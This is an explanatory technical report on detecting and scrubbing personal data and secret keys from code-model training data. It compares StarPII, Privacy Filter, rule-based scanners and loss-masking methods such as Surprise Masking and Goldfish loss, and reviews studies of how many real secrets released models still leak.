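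Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm because a long text has too many possible tag sequences to compare one by one. The algorithm moves through the text once and keeps only the best valid sequence ending in each tag. The program also adds a score for each step from one tag to the next. Users can change these scores to make the program start and continue marking text as private more readily, which raises recall and lowers precision.

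### How BigCode made StarPII

To label training code for StarCoder's detector, StarPII, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, hired 1,399 people in 35 countries through Toloka, a website for small paid tasks. The workers labelled 12,000 files and marked 22,950 items of private data. On average, each worked 3.1 hours and earned about $27. According to Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, the workers received $39,000 in total, or about $3.25 per file, and Toloka waived its fees.

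Li and colleagues used rules to select 7,100 of the files so that rare types would appear more often, but only 308 of the items were keys.

The team then checked the labels in 300 files. Workers had found 99% of the emails but only 53% of the IDs, and about half of the strings they marked as IDs were not IDs, so the team dropped that category. For keys, Li and colleagues report that workers found 91%, and that 78% of the strings they marked were keys. BigCode's *PII dataset* web page swaps these two figures, so the workers may have missed 22% of the keys. A detector trained on such labels learns some of the workers' mistakes.

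For names, emails and usernames, workers also recorded whether each item was in a licence header, was a placeholder or was confidential. More than half of the names were in licence headers, and Li and colleagues thought these might not need removing. But the model was poor at telling the three categories apart, so the team merged them. As a result, StarPII can't be set to leave names in licence headers alone.

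StarPII is based on StarEncoder, a small model with 125 million parameters. The team trained StarEncoder on ordinary code by hiding 15% of the tokens and having it predict them, which took about two days on 64 GPUs. They then added a labelling layer for six categories and trained it on 7,878 of the labelled files, plus the 400 files from SantaCoder's test.

Those 7,878 files contained only 171 keys. The first version of the detector found 53% of the keys in the test files, only slightly more than the rules' 49%. To get more examples, the team trained two other models on SantaCoder's 400 files and used them to label another 18,000 files. Many of the keys and passwords these models labelled were wrong, so the team kept only those with a word such as "key", "auth" or "pwd" in the preceding 100 characters. The team trained StarPII first on these machine-made labels, then on the human labels.

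| Type | Human-labelled training examples | Human labels only: precision / recall | Machine-made labels added: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 4,721 | 94.01% / 98.10% | 97.73% / 98.94% |
| Names | 3,847 | 83.66% / 95.52% | 86.45% / 97.38% |
| IP addresses | 1,941 | 88.95% / 94.43% | 90.10% / 93.86% |
| Usernames | 1,320 | 48.93% / 75.55% | 52.20% / 74.81% |
| Passwords | 390 | 59.16% / 96.62% | 70.94% / 95.96% |
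| Keys | 171 | 60.37% / 53.38% | 62.38% / 80.81% |

The extra labels helped most with keys and passwords, the two types with the fewest human-labelled examples. But because of the keyword condition, a key with no keyword before it presumably counted as ordinary text in the 18,000 files, so StarPII may have learned to ignore such keys.

### How much better is it?

StarPII found about 95 of the 118 keys in the test files and raised about 60 false alarms, while the rules raised 1,540. Because the test had so few keys, StarPII's true recall could plausibly be from 72% to 87%, which is well above the rules' recall.

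The improvement may be even bigger for passwords and names, which SantaCoder's rules didn't cover. StarPII found about 96% of the passwords, but almost 30% of the strings it marked as passwords were something else.

Usernames remained a problem. StarPII was wrong about almost half of the strings it marked as usernames, often because it mistook parts of file paths or decorators (a Python feature that begins with an @ sign) for usernames. Li and colleagues think this happened because workers had labelled usernames inside links to social media. The researchers decided not to redact usernames in code. In GitHub issues, where they already knew who had written each comment, they replaced the commenters' usernames with numbered ones such as "username_1".

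A trained detector also loses precision when keys are rare. StarPII raised 60 false alarms in 4,000 files, or about 15 per 1,000. If one file in 1,000 has a key, StarPII would find 0.8 keys for every 15 false alarms, a precision of about 5%. The same calculation gives the rules a precision of about 0.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because rules had selected most of the labelled files, but a precision of 62% is too optimistic for a whole corpus.

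Before scanning the corpus, the team added rules to correct StarPII's most frequent errors:

- Ignore secrets with fewer than four characters.
- Ignore names without a space.
- Ignore keys that have fewer than nine characters or that aren't gibberish.
- Ignore IP addresses that are invalid, private or on SantaCoder's list of public DNS servers.

These rules raise precision, but some of them, such as the gibberish test, also bring back weaknesses of SantaCoder's pipeline. The scores in the table appear to predate these rules, so the precision and recall of the complete system are unknown.

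The program replaced names, emails, keys and passwords with fixed markers such as "<KEY>". It replaced IP addresses with ones chosen at random from five made-up private addresses, so code that expects an address still has one.

BigCode reused StarPII on the code for StarCoder2 in 2024, and IBM used it for its Granite code models. Any private data that StarPII systematically misses can therefore end up in the training data of several models.

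### StarPII on ordinary sentences

A later test shows how badly a detector can do on text unlike its training data. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, had a language model write about 17,000 sentences containing 16 types of personal data from several countries. They ran three detectors on them: StarPII, a model called Piiranha and Microsoft's Presidio. In the simplest group of sentences, the share in which each detector found nothing at all was:

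| | Sentence names the type of data | Sentence doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 3% | 12% |
| Piiranha | 22% | 39% |
| StarPII | 54% | 91% |

An example of the first kind is "Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011", and the second kind leaves out the words "Zip Code".

This comparison is unfair to StarPII because BigCode never trained it to find most of the 16 types, such as postcodes, passports and bank accounts. Names and emails are a fairer test. StarPII found nothing in 23% of the sentences about names and 22% of those about emails, although it had found at least 97% of both in code. Singh and Narayanan suggest that the difference arises because BigCode trained StarPII on code files. They didn't test private data inside code, so their result is weak evidence about StarPII's accuracy on a Python file. It is more relevant to documentation and long comments, which code corpora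 also contain.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is a newer and larger detector. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token, so it can run on a laptop. It accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 1,024 for StarEncoder. In each of its eight layers, however, a token can draw directly on only the 128 tokens on either side.

Its "secret" category covers API keys, passwords and other credentials. De Bourcy and colleagues trained it to ignore placeholders and sample keys, which StarPII doesn't distinguish from real secrets. They used a GPT-5 model to label public training data that had no labels, so they didn't depend on a large group of paid workers.

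They tested it on CredData, the labelled collection that the *Rare Not Random* post also used. Its F1 was 84.2% when counted by token, with 74.7% precision and 96.5% recall, but only 61.7% when counted by exact string. The test files were a held-out part of CredData, so the model may have trained on the rest. If so, it would probably do worse on a completely new collection.

CredData also contains far more secrets than ordinary code, with 4,583 real credentials in 11,408 files, or about 40 per 100 files. Privacy Filter's precision would be lower on a full corpus, for the same reason as StarPII's.

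A separate test on made-up English sentences measured how much the model depends on nearby clues, such as the words "This is my home landline number" before a phone number:

| Type of data | Recall with the clue before | Recall with the clue after | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Secrets | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |

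An email address is recognizable by itself, so a clue in the surrounding text hardly matters. Secrets often can't be recognized without context, and the model missed almost two-thirds of them when nothing else was in the text. A clue after the secret helped only a little, possibly because OpenAI first trained the model to predict text from left to right and only later changed it to use the text on both sides.

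Programmers often put a clue before the secret, as in `db_password = "sunflower"`. But a token can be alone in a file, or in a call such as `connect("10.0.0.5", "anna", "sunflower")`, where only the order of the values shows which one is the password. Privacy Filter may do better on these cases than the test without clues suggests, since a file usually contains some context and the test had none.

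Privacy Filter shares some weaknesses with rules. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can miss new key formats and secrets split across several pieces of code. It can also wrongly flag hashes, placeholders and other random-looking strings.

### Why the token and string scores differ

A detector gets credit for finding part of a secret under a token score, but an exact-string score, usually called a span score, requires it to mark exactly the whole secret. If the mark starts or ends one token off, it counts as a false alarm and the secret counts as missed.

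Suppose a file has ten keys of 20 tokens each. A detector marks five of them perfectly and misses the last token of each of the other five. It has found 195 of the 200 tokens, so its token recall is 97.5%. But only five of its ten marks are exact, so its span precision, recall and F1 are all 50%.

The length of each secret also affects token recall. Suppose another file has one private cryptographic key of 900 tokens and ten passwords of 10 tokens each. A detector that finds the key and misses every password has a token recall of 90%, because it has found 900 of the 1,000 tokens. Its span recall is 9%, because it has found one of the 11 secrets.

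De Bourcy and colleagues say that boundary errors in partly detected secrets lower the span score on CredData. Some of these errors matter more than others for scrubbing. The last two characters of a long random key are useless to an attacker if the scrubber leaves them behind, but half of a short password may be enough to guess the rest. If the detected span also includes the closing quotation mark, scrubbing removes the whole secret but can break the code.

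The span score therefore understates how well the scrubber protects privacy, and the token score can be high even when the scrubber misses passwords. It would be more useful to report the share of secrets from which the scrubber removes enough to make the rest useless, with separate figures for passwords and long keys.

### Scanners compared on CredData

CredData also allows a comparison between rules and trained detectors. Biringa and Kul (2025), in *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, list these scores from the collection's own benchmark:

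| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CredSweeper | Rules, then a trained model | 91.6% | 80.7% | 85.8% |
| Gitleaks | Rules | 52.5% | 24.4% | 33.3% |
| detect-secrets | Rules | 14.1% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Credential Digger | Rules, then a trained model | 8.9% | 10.4% | 9.6% |

CredSweeper did far better than the scanners that use only rules, but Samsung made both CredSweeper and CredData, so the scanner's developers probably knew this kind of data well. Gitleaks had a similar advantage on SecretBench, where its recall was 88%. Credential Digger also combines rules with a trained model and had the lowest F1 of the four, so adding a model doesn't guarantee good results.

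Biringa and Kul's model sorts strings into eight types of credential and has no category for harmless strings. Sorting known secrets by type is much easier than finding them in code, so the model's reported F1 of 98.5% isn't comparable with CredSweeper's score and doesn't support their conclusion that it beats CredSweeper.

*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on excerpts from CredData. It scores each scanner by the characters marked, which gives partial credit, as a token score does. Privacy Filter and CredSweeper both scored higher than Gitleaks and detect-secrets.

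Tyagi and colleagues work at OpenAI, and some of them helped make Privacy Filter, but they were proposing a different method, which scored lower than Privacy Filter. Their method, designed mainly for use during training, flags text to which a general language model assigns low probability. Its F1 on CredData was 47.1%, higher than that of either rule-based scanner, even though the model had not been trained to recognize secrets. Its weakness was false alarms, because unusual code can be just as improbable as a key.

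About half of the labelled strings in these excerpts were real credentials, so the comparison is good evidence that the two trained systems separate real secrets from similar strings better than the two rule-based scanners do.

No published test compares StarPII and Privacy Filter on the same code. Running Privacy Filter on StarCoder's 4,000 test files could show which is better.

### Rules that propose and models that judge

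CredSweeper uses rules to find suspicious strings and a model to discard the false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* describes the same approach with a larger model. Strings that match any of the 761 patterns used for SecretBench become candidates, and a language model classifies each one as a secret or not, based on the string and about 200 characters of the surrounding code.

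The researchers trained several open models on 24,000 labelled candidates. The best, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, reached an F1 of 98.5%. It flagged four of 1,500 harmless strings as secrets and missed 37 of 1,500 real secrets. Without this training, the same model had an F1 of 41%. GPT-4o, a larger general model from 2024, reached 94% with a few examples in its prompt.

Such a judge could solve most of the precision problem. In the earlier example, a rule finds half of the keys in 300 million files and wrongly flags 1% of the other files, which yields 150,000 real keys and about three million false alarms. A judge with the error rates above would keep about 146,000 of the real keys and only 8,000 of the false alarms, raising precision from 5% to about 95%. Recall would be only 49%, because the judge never receives the keys that the rule missed.

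The reported F1 of 98.5% leaves out those missed keys, since every string in the test had already matched a pattern. It may also be too high for other reasons. SecretBench counts repeated copies of a secret, and the researchers chose their test strings at random, so copies of one key could be in both the training and test data. Also, 38% of the secrets in SecretBench are private cryptographic keys, which usually begin with a recognizable line, and only 1% are passwords. In one example, the model judged a login function that compares the password with the word "password" to be harmless. The researchers counted this as correct because the string isn't complex or random, but it could be someone's real password.

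A judge is more useful when it lets developers loosen the rules, for example by turning the keyword rules in SantaCoder's pipeline back on. Suppose the looser rules find 80% of the keys but wrongly flag 10% of the other files. After the judge removes most of the 30 million false alarms, recall would be 78% and precision about 75%. Recall is much higher than with the stricter rule, but the judge has to process ten times as many candidates.

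### What the extra accuracy costs

StarPII took 800 GPU-hours to scan StarCoder's 815 GB of data, or about one GPU-hour per gigabyte. Training StarCoderBase on this data took 320,256 GPU-hours, so the scan added only 0.25%. Training StarEncoder, the model from which StarPII was fine-tuned, had taken about 3,000 GPU-hours, but later developers could reuse StarPII without repeating that work.

The scan would cost $4,000 at $5 per hour, the price that Tyagi and colleagues assume for renting a newer GPU. That is about a tenth of what BigCode paid for the labels. But at the same speed, scanning all 110 terabytes of The Stack v3 would take about 108,000 GPU-hours, a third of the computing used to train StarCoderBase.

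The 8-billion-parameter judge takes 0.19 seconds per candidate on one consumer GPU. It would take about 160 hours to check the three million candidates from the stricter rule, and about 1,600 hours to check the 30 million from the looser rules. At that speed, the judge uses less GPU time than StarPII's scan only if the rules flag fewer than about 15 million candidates, or one for every 20 files. Processing many candidates at once should make the judge faster.

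Having a large model process every file is still expensive. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that, per million tokens, Privacy Filter costs $0.16 and rewriting whole documents with GPT-5.5 to remove personal details costs about $25. Assuming three to four characters per token, StarCoder's data has roughly 200 to 270 billion tokens. Scanning it with Privacy Filter would cost about $30,000 to $45,000, and rewriting it with GPT-5.5 would cost at least $5 million.

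Larger models are more accurate, at least on documents. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents such as emails, medical records and legal forms. Its score runs up to 1 and rewards removing clearly private items without removing harmless text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and the best large models scored 0.71 using file-editing tools. A developer could save money by running a small detector on every file and a large model only on doubtful strings.

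### Labels, names and inspection

Labelling remains a large expense because a detector works best on the kind of data it was trained on. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on made-up legal and medical questions, where only details about the person asking counted as private. Its F1 was 54.5%, rising to 96.2% after further training on a tenth of that collection's training data. Much of the improvement probably came from learning which details the collection counts as private. A corpus builder who wants to keep names in licence headers, for example, would have to label enough of them to teach the detector not to flag them.

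Language models can now supply many of these labels, but people still need to check them. De Bourcy and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review disputed labels in a collection of made-up texts. Human reviewers agreed with it in all 100 cases they checked where it judged that a label was missing, but only 85% of the time when it reviewed labelled strings that Privacy Filter had not marked.

Checking also requires an agreed definition of private data. In a study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, people removed 89% of the clearly private items but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. For the context-dependent items, individual participants ranged from removing almost none to nearly all. Collecting more labels won't settle such disagreements, so the developer has to choose a policy.

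Detectors can also protect some people less well than others. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming customs. On texts of roughly the same format, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the private data in English but only 80.1% in Hausa. StarPII requires a name to contain a space, so it excludes single names, which many Indonesians have, and Chinese names written in Chinese characters. Li and colleagues also removed non-English GitHub issues from the training data because the name detector needed English text. This avoided some missed names but lost those discussions.

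Finally, a trained detector is harder to inspect and repair than a set of rules. If Gitleaks misses a key because a comma follows it, a programmer can find and correct the expression responsible, but no single line of code explains why StarPII misses a key. Developers can collect similar examples and retrain StarPII, but that may change its decisions on other strings, so they have to repeat every test. They also can't freely publish the training examples. BigCode's labelled files contain real names, passwords and keys, so anyone who wants to study them must first agree to conditions, including a ban on sharing them.

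Measuring a detector's recall on a whole corpus is also expensive. Finding about 100 keys would require labelling 100,000 random files. At BigCode's rate of $3.25 per file, that would cost $325,000, more than eight times what BigCode paid for all of StarPII's labels.

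## Does scrubbing stop the trained model from leaking?

Scrubbing can prevent most leaks in an experiment, but at least one released model trained on scrubbed data still reproduces real secrets. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that BigCode used StarPII to scrub the source code, GitHub issues and pull requests in StarCoder2's training data. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) still extracted 210 real secrets from the 15-billion-parameter version, as they report in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*.

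A detector's precision and recall measure how well it finds private data in the corpus, but privacy depends on what people can extract from the trained model. Recall counts every missed string equally, even though a missed email address that occurs once may never leak and a missed key with hundreds of copies probably will. Leakage also depends on what the developer does with each string the detector finds.

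### Four ways to treat a detected string

Dropping the whole file protects privacy best, because it also removes any secrets the detector missed in that file. However, the dropped files are often login scripts, database connections and server settings, so the model learns from fewer examples of these.

With a marker like StarCoder's, the line `api_key = "<KEY>"` is still valid Python, and the model learns to write a placeholder that no user will mistake for a working key. Markers cause more trouble where a program needs a value of a certain form. A function that checks email addresses may reject `<EMAIL>`, and a test that needs two users with different addresses fails if both become the same marker. If the filter wrongly flags a commit hash as a key, the model may learn to write `<KEY>` where a version belongs.

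How much redaction reduces performance also depends on the task. *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (2024) reports the effect of removing personal data from questions put to several models. Claude's performance fell by 0.3% on the least affected task and by 95% on the most affected. The test redacted the questions rather than the training data, and it used ordinary text, so it is weak evidence about code models.

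A realistic fake keeps the form of the original, so a function that checks email addresses will still accept the random example.com addresses that Ben Allal and colleagues used for SantaCoder. Fake keys are a worse idea because they would train the model to write hardcoded keys that look real, and anyone testing the model for leaks would have trouble telling them from memorized secrets. Fakes do make it harder for an attacker to pick out the real strings that the detector missed. This helps more with names than with live keys, because an attacker can try each key.

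The developer can also keep the text as it is and exclude the private string from the training loss. If mⱼ is 1 for each token of a private string and 0 for every other token, the loss becomes

−Σ (1 − mⱼ) log Pr(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

The model still receives the key as context for the code that follows, but training no longer rewards it for predicting the key. The code stays intact, and a false alarm only means the model misses a little training on a few harmless tokens. But the model has to learn what to write after `api_key = "` from other examples. The secret also stays in the corpus, so the developer can't safely publish it, and anyone who trains on a copy without the exclusions trains on the secrets too.

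### How Surprise Masking finds private strings

The best evidence on excluding strings from the loss comes from an experiment that Tyagi and colleagues at OpenAI published in October 2026. Their method, Surprise Masking, uses a reference model that hasn't trained on the private data. Such a model assigns a random key a much lower probability than most ordinary code.

The program moves through each file in overlapping windows of four tokens. For each window, it averages the negative logarithm of the probabilities that the reference model gives the tokens. Here are two windows with invented probabilities:

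| Window | Probabilities of its four tokens | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Part of a key | 0.01, 0.005, 0.02, 0.01 | 4.61 |

With a threshold of 3, the program would select only the second window. In the main experiment, it excluded a token from the loss only if all four windows containing that token were above the threshold. This keeps the exclusion from spreading to ordinary code beside a key. The program then excluded any exact copies of each excluded string in the same made-up user's files.

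### The test with 100 private values

Tyagi and colleagues needed data in which they knew every private string. They had GPT-5.6 write programming tasks and solutions for ExStruct, a code library released after the training data cutoff of their test model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model could solve none of the tasks before it was trained on this data, so any later success came from that training.

They then made up 100 private values: 25 usernames, 25 folder paths, 25 account IDs and 25 recovery credentials. Each value appeared in 100 of the 11,250 training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, training the existing model further with two passes through these examples.

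In the leak test, the model received about the first 75% of each value's tokens and had 128 attempts to complete the rest. An attempt counted as a success if correcting it required edits to no more than 35% of the hidden tokens.

| Type of value | Recovered after ordinary training | Recovered with Surprise Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | 9.3% | 0% |
| Folder paths | 94.7% | 0% |
| Account IDs | 86.7% | 9.3% |
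| Recovery credentials | 74.7% | 0% |
| **All values** | **66.3%** | **2.3%** |

If only exact completions count, the total fell from 54.3% to zero. The model solved 61% of programming tasks in five attempts after ordinary training and 67% with Surprise Masking. That difference is within the noise, but there is no sign that the method made the model worse at programming.

In GPT-2-small, a much smaller model trained from scratch, extraction fell from 97% to 18% at a moderate threshold and to 2% at the strictest one. Excluding the same number of tokens at random left extraction above 90%.

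These results came from the strictest threshold, which excluded 98.5% of the private tokens from the loss during fine-tuning. A looser threshold excluded 79%, and the attack still recovered 21% of the values. When Tyagi and colleagues used their own labels to exclude exactly the private strings, the attack recovered nothing. So excluding a string from the loss works well in this test, and the remaining leaks come from strings the program missed.

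Privacy Filter, the trained detector, did little to reduce extraction, although it had beaten Surprise Masking at finding credentials in CredData. One reason may be that many of the private values, such as a folder path containing a customer's name, don't look like standard personal data or credentials. The difference in measures also contributes to the reversal, because false alarms lower Surprise Masking's score on CredData but do little harm in training.

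### Dropping examples and other alternatives

Tyagi and colleagues also tried other treatments on the strings that Surprise Masking had selected:

| Treatment | Values recovered | Recovered exactly | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 54% | 61% |
| Exclude the strings from the loss | 2% | 0% | 67% |
| Exclude them and also hide them from the model | 4% | 0% | 68% |
| Reduce their effect on training to a quarter | 32% | 29% | 50% |
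| Drop every example that contains one | 2% | 0% | 28% |

The first two rows are averages of three training runs, and the others are single runs. Weakening the training signal by three-quarters only halved extraction, so weakening it is a poor substitute for removing it completely.

Dropping examples looks much worse here than it would on a real corpus. Almost nine in ten examples contained a private value by design, and false alarms removed most of the rest, leaving only 293, which the training run repeated about 77 times. A developer who drops 1% of a corpus of 300 million files should lose far less.

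The experiment didn't test replacing strings with `<KEY>` markers or realistic fakes. The closest equivalent it tested was hiding the strings from the model as well as excluding them from the loss, which worked about as well as exclusion alone. This suggests that a marker would also prevent most leaks if the detector found the same strings.

### How far do these results apply?

The test makes extraction unusually easy. Each value occurred 100 times and the model went through the examples twice, so it trained on each value about 200 times. The test also assumes an attacker who already has three-quarters of a key, which is rare. But the prompt left out the code around the value, which makes the test harder than a real attack in that respect. The percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they don't estimate the risk from a real model.

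Surprise Masking may also miss a key that has been public on GitHub for years, because the key won't be surprising if it was in the reference model's training data. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its private values were new. To choose a threshold, the developer also needs labelled examples that resemble the corpus. Tyagi and colleagues tested coding ability on a single library, and they caution that the method gives no formal guarantee of privacy.

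Surprise Masking can also suppress private information that no scrubber looks for. In another test, ten made-up programmers each had a harmless habit that could help identify who wrote the code, such as ending Python lines with semicolons. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model reproduced the habits in 24% of tasks. Surprise Masking cut this to 1.3%, while Privacy Filter left it at 24%.

### Excluding tokens without looking for secrets

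Goldfish loss, an older method, excludes some tokens from the loss without trying to find private data. It chooses them with a hash of the preceding text, so it excludes the same tokens each time a passage repeats. The model never learns to predict those tokens in the passage, so it tends to diverge from the original text when it reaches them.

Goldfish loss works well against long copied passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which an 8-billion-parameter model trained on book passages 128 times. With ordinary training, most of its continuations scored above 0.95 for overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect copy. With Goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4. Excluding 2% of tokens from the loss was enough, and the model did about as well on other tasks as with ordinary training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, gives similar results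 for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Short keys are harder to protect because the method may not exclude any of their tokens. If it excludes 2% of tokens at random, a 20-token key has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of having none excluded. Excluding more tokens protects better but slows training. If a quarter of tokens are excluded, as in the test in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. In the experiment by Tyagi and colleagues, Goldfish loss reduced extraction but made the model considerably worse at the programming tasks.

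### A key with 100 copies

Repetition makes a string easier to memorize and also gives the detector more chances to miss a copy. If the detector finds each copy with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all n copies is rⁿ. A detector with 96.5% recall therefore has about a 3% chance (0.965¹⁰⁰) of finding every copy of a key that appears 100 times.

| Copies of the key | All found at 80.8% recall | At 96.5% recall | At 99.9% recall |
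|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 12% | 70% | 99% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 37% |

The 80.8% is StarPII's recall for keys, and the 96.5% is Privacy Filter's token recall on CredData.

The 3% makes the problem look worse than it is, because the detector would leave only 3.5 of the 100 copies on average. If output rises as steeply with the number of copies here as Kandpal and colleagues found, that reduction would make the model output the key more than 20,000 times less often.

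But a detector's errors aren't independent. If it misses a key in one settings file, it will miss that key in every identical file. It also tends to make the same error when the surrounding text is similar. It may miss all 100 copies of a key that lacks a helpful variable name, yet find every copy of an easier key.

If the errors are completely dependent, the detector removes every copy of 96.5% of the keys and leaves all 100 copies of each of the others. Recall and the number of copies left are the same as before, but the copies belong to fewer keys. Kandpal and colleagues' relationship implies that the model would produce keys about 400 times as often as with independent errors. Real errors are somewhere between these extremes, so we can't tell from recall per copy how much a model will leak. Tyagi and colleagues similarly note that two masking methods can cover the same share of private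 tokens, yet one may leave every copy of a particular value exposed.

Searching the corpus for more copies of each detected string helps a great deal when the detector's errors are independent from one copy to the next, but it doesn't help with a key that the detector misses everywhere. It is also unsafe for short passwords, because a search for the password "sunflower" would also remove the word from gardening software.

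### What released models still leak

Nie and colleagues tested five code models on 1,200 public files containing six types of key. A model can invent a string in the right format, so they had to separate real secrets from invented ones. They counted a string as real if the service it was for accepted it or, failing that, if it appeared on GitHub as more than a usage example. They later tested eight more types, with 100 files for each.

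| Model | Six main types: plausible strings | Confirmed real | Eight further types: plausible strings | Confirmed real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableCode-3B | 509 | 95 | 236 | 8 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B | 615 | 199 | 232 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 467 | 214 | 209 | 17 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 698 | 358 | 253 | 50 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 395 | 210 | 209 | 1 |

About 40% of the plausible strings of the main types were real, a total of 1,076, but only 7% of those of other types were. Counting key-like strings in a model's output would therefore greatly overstate its leaks. The models also memorized examples from documentation, such as a sample Tencent key ending in the word "EXAMPLE" that DeepSeek-Coder repeated.

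Finding a model's long random key on GitHub is strong evidence that the model memorized it, because a model has practically no chance of guessing one. The totals are probably too low, since a revoked key that its owner has deleted from GitHub counts as invented. But many of the real secrets were not dangerous. The most common type was Stripe's test keys, which programmers use to try out payment software without moving real money. The five models also produced 47 of Stripe's live keys.

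StarCoder2 was the largest of the five models, but it leaked fewer secrets than CodeLlama and only one of the further types. Scrubbing may have helped, but the models also differ in their training data and methods. Measuring the effect of scrubbing would require comparing the same model trained with and without it.

Newer general models also leak private data. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 6,000 test cases on each of three OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models. They confirmed an average of 106 leaks per OpenAI model (17.6 per thousand test cases) and 80 per DeepSeek model (13.3 per thousand).

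Their checks removed most candidates. For the average OpenAI model, another language model classified 1,489 values as plausible. A GitHub search then narrowed these to about 302 that appeared between one and 100 times, since more common strings are usually example values. Two researchers read the matching code and accepted 106.

Ge and colleagues' count of leaks, which they call a conservative minimum, may be too high for values that are easy to guess. Dates of birth had the highest rate for the OpenAI models, at 50 per thousand test cases, but a model could easily invent a date that also appears somewhere on GitHub. The evidence is better for secret keys, with an average of eight confirmed per OpenAI model and six per DeepSeek model. The training data of these models isn't public, so we can't tell from the leaks how well any scrubber worked.

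### Removing some records can expose others

Even correct removals can change the risk to the records that remain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using models that classify small images. They ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data. When set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images from outside the training data, the attack identified 1.5% of the 50,000 training images.

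They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models. The attack had previously identified only 0.1% of the other 45,000 images, so the rate should have stayed at about 0.1%, but it rose to 0.6%. Some images that had been safe were now exposed.

Measurement noise was too small to explain the increase in exposure, and removing 5,000 random images didn't have the same effect. Duplicate images weren't the cause either. The model also wasn't just using freed-up capacity to memorize new images, because adding 5,000 unrelated, wrongly labelled images didn't protect the others. The most likely explanation is that an unusual image stands out less when the training data contains similar unusual images. For ten newly exposed images, removing 25 influential neighbours of each produced more than half of the increase in exposure.

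Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, once each, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. They then removed every address the model leaked from the text and fine-tuned the original model again on what remained. Given the same prompts, the new model leaked addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds of this before the prompts extracted no more addresses, and other prompts might still have extracted some.

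Training the same model twice can give slightly different results, so the researchers also trained five new models without removing anything. In every comparison, the models trained after removals revealed more new addresses than these five did. The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability, which suggests they were close to leaking from the start.

Scrubbing may still reduce leaks overall. In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the same set of email addresses. A model trained on half of them leaked 57, while one trained on all of them leaked 283. The first tenth of the addresses leaked up to 7.5 times as often when the other nine-tenths were also in the data. A scrubber that removes most email addresses may therefore also protect the ones it misses. Removing only the addresses found by a leak test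 is less reliable, because the model may then leak others instead.

Training a model on other text can also make it reveal an address that it did not reveal in an earlier test. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed text containing matching names from the later training, the model revealed only ten of these addresses. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new code should therefore test it again for private data from the original corpus. These effects may be weaker for random keys, which share little text with one another, but neither study tested keys.

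## How does cleaning compare with removing data after training?

Cleaning removes only the private data that the developer finds before training. Once the model is in use, a person may ask for their data to be removed, or someone may discover a live key that the scrubber missed. Deleting the data from the corpus then keeps it out of future training runs but doesn't change the existing model.

If a model has already been trained on private data, its developer can retrain it from scratch without that data, use unlearning to change the existing model, or block the data from the model's output. If the data is a secret, such as an API key, its owner can also revoke it.

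### Revoking a key

Revocation is the best response to a leaked key because it makes the key useless everywhere it appears, including the model's output, every copy of the corpus, other companies' models and GitHub. It takes very little effort, and the owner can check that it worked by trying the key.

A model developer can't revoke someone else's key, so they have to notify the owner or the service that issued it. The owner then has to put a new key into every program that used the old one.

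Some secrets are harder to replace. If a person uses one password on several sites, they have to change it on all of them. Nobody can cancel a private key that controls Bitcoin, so its owner has to move the money to a new key. Revocation does not protect names, email addresses or other personal data.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to erasure, which lets them require an organization to delete their personal data in certain cases, for example if it holds sensitive data without a legal justification. They can also object to the use of their data for reasons specific to their situation, and the organization must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In a February 2026 announcement, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, described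 erasure as one of the most frequently used GDPR rights and a common subject of complaints.

These rights belong to individuals, so a company whose API key leaks usually can't use them. But the company can revoke the key, so the law mainly covers data that can't be revoked.

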